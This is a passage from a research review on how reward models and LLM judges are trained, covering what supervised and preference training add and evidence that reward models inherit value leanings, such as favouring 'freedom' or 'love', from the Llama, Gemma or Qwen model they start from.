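A supervised stage has a clearer benefit in a narrower task. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to decide which of two texts better matches an author's style, given one sample of that author's writing. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the example judgements for about 17,200 pairs. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for a correct ranking, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an unreadable answer.

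| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News articles (%) | Mixed genres (%) | Genres absent from training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Supervised stage only | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 |
| Both | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |

In the new genres, the supervised stage alone added 9.8 points and reinforcement learning alone added 7.8, but together they added 19.9. The supervised stage seems to make reinforcement learning more effective, perhaps because the judge starts with longer and better-organized analyses. The test texts came from only a handful of authors, so the exact figures may not hold for other writers.

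The paper describes the version without the supervised stage as reinforcement learning on the "pretrained base model", but that model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RM-R1's version without distillation also started from an Instruct model. The two ablations therefore show what a second supervised stage adds to a model that already follows instructions, but they don't test whether a judge needs the initial instruction tuning.

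### What preference training adds to an instruction-tuned judge

Instruct models are fairly good judges without further training. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 84.0 and 85.8 on RewardBench when prompted. NVIDIA then trained the first on its preference pairs to name the better response, and Chen and colleagues trained the second with the full RM-R1 method. Both models kept their output layers, so the changes do not include the effect of adding a reward head:

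| RewardBench section | Change for the Llama model | Change for the Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Chat Hard | +9.8 | +8.8 |
| Safety | +10.3 | +5.1 |
| Reasoning | +4.9 | +8.9 |

The two projects used different models, data and training methods, but preference training improved the same kinds of judgment in both. The models could already tell a strong response from a weak one before this training. With it, they learned to reject polished responses that miss the question and to judge refusals more as the annotators did. The probes showed a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where harmlessness improved more than helpfulness or correctness.

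Some of this may reflect policy more than skill. A model can interpret a request correctly without having learned where a particular developer draws the line between helping and refusing. Preference pairs supply that information, while instruction data supply it only through examples of what to do.

A larger model can partly make up for missing preference training. In the style experiment, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 93.7% on the new genres with no training for the task, compared with 92.3% for the fully trained 7-billion-parameter judge. But the same model was still weak on Chat Hard, despite its size.

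Tülu 3 8B SFT would give a cleaner estimate of what instruction tuning alone provides than a model that has been through Meta's preference training. Researchers could prompt it to judge the responses in RewardBench 2 and compare its score with the 68.2 it reached after preference training with a reward head.

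## Values and preferences inherited from the starting model

A reward model also has to score replies to questions that have no right answer, such as what matters most in life. Preference data may contain few comparisons relevant to such questions, so the scores may depend on the language model the reward model started from. The best-documented example is a difference between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma.

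### Scoring every token as an answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten public reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply. Testing every token is feasible because Gemma's vocabulary has only about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000. This search always finds the highest-scoring one-token reply, which sampling could miss.

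Two of the reward models had the same developer and the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B gave its highest to variants of "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers think this came from the preference data, where such words may appear mainly in rejected responses.

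The choice between Llama and Gemma, taken alone, explained 27% of the variation in how closely the ten models' rankings agreed. When the researchers also included RewardBench position, developer and size, RewardBench position explained most of the variation, and the effect of the starting model was no longer significant at the 5% level. However, starting model and RewardBench position are hard to separate in this sample, because the three highest-placed models all started from Gemma 2 27B and the next six all started from Llama 3 models.

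### Agency and communion in ten reward models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference more systematically with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers two broad kinds of value. Agency concerns individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion concerns relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

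The team wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They varied the adjective, the scope ("ever", "in the world" or "of all time") and the request for a one-word answer. For these prompts, they scored only the words on the lists, not the whole vocabulary, to save computation. They then ranked the words by score and compared the median ranks of agency and communion words.

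The six Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher on the positive prompts than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the scores reflect what each model treats as good.

The two families' averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If both families' results followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen result from the higher family would exceed one from the lower family about 61% of the time, so the two overlap considerably.

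Both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. They averaged 5 communion tokens and no agency tokens, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens.

Ten models are a small sample, and three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. The statistical tests may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten models can be divided into groups of four and six in only 210 ways, so a test that shuffled whole models could not produce a p-value below about 0.005. Some of the reported p-values are below 0.001, which suggests that the tests counted answers to different prompts as separate observations. But the prompts are close paraphrases, so agreement among the answers is weak evidence of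 how other Llama or Gemma reward models would behave.

A second word list, based on five moral concepts, gave less consistent results. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a moral preference.

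Such tendencies can come from pretraining. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, even as answers to the "worst thing" prompt. They suspected that word probabilities from pretraining were influencing the scores. Word frequency alone cannot explain why Llama and Gemma differ, but the two families could have learned different probabilities for the same words.

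### Tracing the difference to the pretrained models

The team next measured the probability that the language models themselves assigned to a word as the reply. They compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, in both instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, on 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies.

The same pattern appeared at both stages. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher on positive prompts, and the pattern reversed on negative ones. Christian and colleagues tested it as a three-way interaction between model, word category and type of prompt. The test statistic was $F(1, 208) = 58.3$ for the instruction-tuned versions and 43.2 for the pretrained ones. One can convert these figures into a share of variance, leaving out what the other effects explain:

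$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F}{F + 208}$$

This gives 22% for the instruction-tuned versions and 17% for the pretrained ones, so most of the difference was already present after pretraining, at least in this pair of models. The later stages may have strengthened it slightly, but the researchers did not test whether the change was larger than chance. The test also treats the 54 prompts as independent and includes only one model from each family.

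### The mixture-weighted log-ratio

A word list can miss differences in words that nobody thought to include, so the team also compared the two language models over all the tokens they share. The raw score for each token is the implicit reward, $\log q - \log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ is its probability under Llama. Up to a constant factor and a constant for each prompt, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under the usual RLHF objective.

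The raw score fails on rare tokens. Most of a vocabulary consists of tokens that neither model would ever give as an answer, and their tiny probabilities can differ by a factor of a million. To keep such tokens from dominating the ranking, Christian and colleagues weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities and called the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

$$\mathrm{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

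Suppose that the two models assign these probabilities:

| Token | $p$ (Gemma) | $q$ (Llama) | Raw log-ratio | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| "Love" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| A stray code fragment | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 13.8 | 0.000007 |

The raw ratio puts the code fragment far above "Freedom", although Llama would produce the fragment only once in a million answers. The weighted score puts the fragment close to zero. Swapping the two models only reverses the sign of each score, so the ranking doesn't depend on which one comes first.

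To check the method, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tested whether eight candidate scores could recover those words by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. Four scores ranked all ten words at the top when the test used the chat template from fine-tuning. Without the template, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with one weighted only by the second model's probability, and the team chose the mixture-weighted score because it is symmetric.

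The mixture-weighted score, however, only shows where the two models' likely answers differ most. It is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other.

The team compared Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the "greatest thing" prompt, giving higher scores to tokens that Llama favored more strongly relative to Gemma. Of the 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39. The lowest score went to a pair of asterisks, the Markdown code for bold type, so the largest difference in Gemma's direction concerned formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

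The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. This may mean that larger models differ more in their values. A simpler possibility is that they put more probability on their top answer, which would widen the gap because the score gives more weight to probable tokens.

### Training on the same preference data

The public reward models differ not only in starting model but also in size, data and training method. To control for these other differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and the Bradley–Terry loss. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from version 0.2 of the Skywork dataset. Others used samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection of about 850,000.

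On the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models' rankings of agency and communion words was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over roughly the first third of the run, then stayed about the same until the end. Preference training raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its scores for communion words such as "neighbors". It raised the Llama-based model's scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

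More preference pairs reduced the gap, while their source had little effect. The researchers estimate that closing the gap between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. Benchmark scores showed a similar pattern, as the advantage of an instruction-tuned checkpoint was smaller in the study with more preference data.

Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs will not always be enough. Reward models that the team trained from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and this preference did not weaken during training on the Skywork data. The gap between Qwen and Llama also remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.

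The second result comes from public reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The Llama-based and Gemma-based versions still differed strikingly. But that team had kept the language-modelling head during preference training, a method designed to preserve useful features. It may also preserve inherited preferences, so these models do not show what ordinary training with that many pairs would do.

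The team trained its reward models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This may also have made the gap more durable in its own runs, since training the whole network could move a reward model further from its starting point. The paper also reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, and it tracks the gap over the course of training for only one prompt.

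Skywork-Reward-V2 would allow a stronger test of whether more data removes the difference. Its Llama and Qwen versions were trained on the same 26 million curated pairs, and both are public. Anyone could use them to score the agency and communion words, but neither was among the ten models in the study.

### Favouring text from related models

A reward model's starting model can also influence how it judges complete responses. Malik and colleagues tested this on eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. They ranked the eight responses to each prompt by each reward model's scores and compared the average ranks.

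Malik and colleagues found that Tülu-based reward models ranked Tülu's responses higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models did, and that the same pattern held for the other two groups. The differences were small but statistically significant. Response quality alone cannot explain them, because every reward model judged the same responses. Malik and colleagues still found the differences when they compared reward models trained on the same preference data.

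This result is more informative about the later training stages than the work on agency and communion is. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, so the reason their reward models favour different text must lie in the training that followed. Instruction tuning is not necessarily the cause, because the Tülu group included reward models that started from the DPO and RLVR checkpoints.

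In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect by measuring how typical each response was of a particular language model. They took the log-probability that the model assigned to the response, divided it by the response's length in bytes, and subtracted the median of the same figure for nine other models. They then correlated the result with five reward models' scores for 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts.

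The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. Fein and colleagues note that the average corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ranked scores. They suggest that this sensitivity to style may partly explain why reward models from the policy's own lineage worked better in PPO.

There are two reasons to doubt that these correlations reflect the starting model. First, one of the five reward models started from DeBERTa, an older kind of language model that does not generate text, and its average was 0.10, about the same as the others. Preference data that contain many responses from particular models could produce the effect regardless of the starting model. Second, the calculation pools responses to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable, so some of the correlation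 may reflect differences between prompts.

Even a real preference for familiar text in the reward model might have little effect during PPO. If the reward model added the same bonus to every response from the policy, the bonus would cancel out, because PPO updates depend on how a score compares with the expected score. Only differences in familiarity among the policy's responses would affect training. The bonus would matter more when developers use a reward model to choose among responses from several language models.

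### Biases that follow the data or the starting model

Three of Fein and colleagues' reward models are versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 with different starting models. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as Skywork's Llama version did. Together they allow a rough comparison between changing the starting model and changing the preference training:

| Measure | Skywork, Qwen3-8B | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B |
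|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a wrong answer that the user suggested (%) | 23.7 | 30.8 | 58.3 |
| Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The first row covers only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. Changing the starting model from Qwen to Llama raised the rate of agreement with a user's wrong answer by 7 percentage points, while changing the preference training raised it by almost 28. Size also mattered more than model family, since Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen version had a rate of 43.1%.

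The second row shows whether a reward model prefers high stated confidence when the answer is correct and low stated confidence when it is wrong. On this measure, the two Llama-based models were closer to each other than the two Skywork models were. This bias may depend more on the starting model, though three reward models are too few to be sure.

### From single words to complete responses

Scoring single words makes an exhaustive search possible, but people rarely ask for one-word answers. Preference pairs usually contain much longer responses, so training rarely involves comparing "love" with "freedom". Inherited features may matter more for one-word responses than for responses that the preference data cover well.

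In 2025, Christian and colleagues used an optimization method to search for high-scoring sequences of several tokens and found patterns similar to those for single tokens. This is only limited evidence about ordinary answers, because the method constructed the sequences to score well. A better test would compare two full responses to a practical question, such as whether to take a job far from one's family, where one response stresses independence and the other stresses relationships.

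The effect on a trained policy is even less certain. Christian and colleagues expect the leanings to carry over, but they did not train a policy with any of these reward models. The policy's starting model also matters, because the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy close to it. Researchers could train two copies of the same policy, one with a Llama-based reward model and the other with a Gemma-based reward model built from the same preference data, then compare the copies' answers to questions about values.

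The study shows that the choice of starting model can influence a reward model's values, but it doesn't show that either model family is wrong or represents people badly. People disagree about the relative importance of freedom and love, and the study does not compare the agency and communion rankings with the views of any particular population.

### Separating pretraining from instruction tuning

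The title of the 2026 paper attributes the inherited values to pretraining, and the word probabilities support that explanation for the difference between Llama and Gemma. The evidence about reward models is less direct because every reward model the team trained started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint. The experiments therefore cannot show how much instruction tuning changed the values acquired in pretraining.

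At least two possibilities would produce a similar difference between the Llama and Gemma families. Instruction tuning may leave the pretrained model's leanings mostly intact, in which case reward models built from the pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints would rank the words in much the same way. Or it may change those leanings considerably, but in a similar direction for both families, so that both rankings change while the gap between the families stays the same.

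A direct test could use existing reward models. The Allen Institute for AI has released reward models built from both the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on the same combined preference data. Researchers could score the agency and communion words with both and compare the rankings. Adding a reward model built from Tülu 3 8B SFT would help separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of the preference training that Meta's Instruct model also received.
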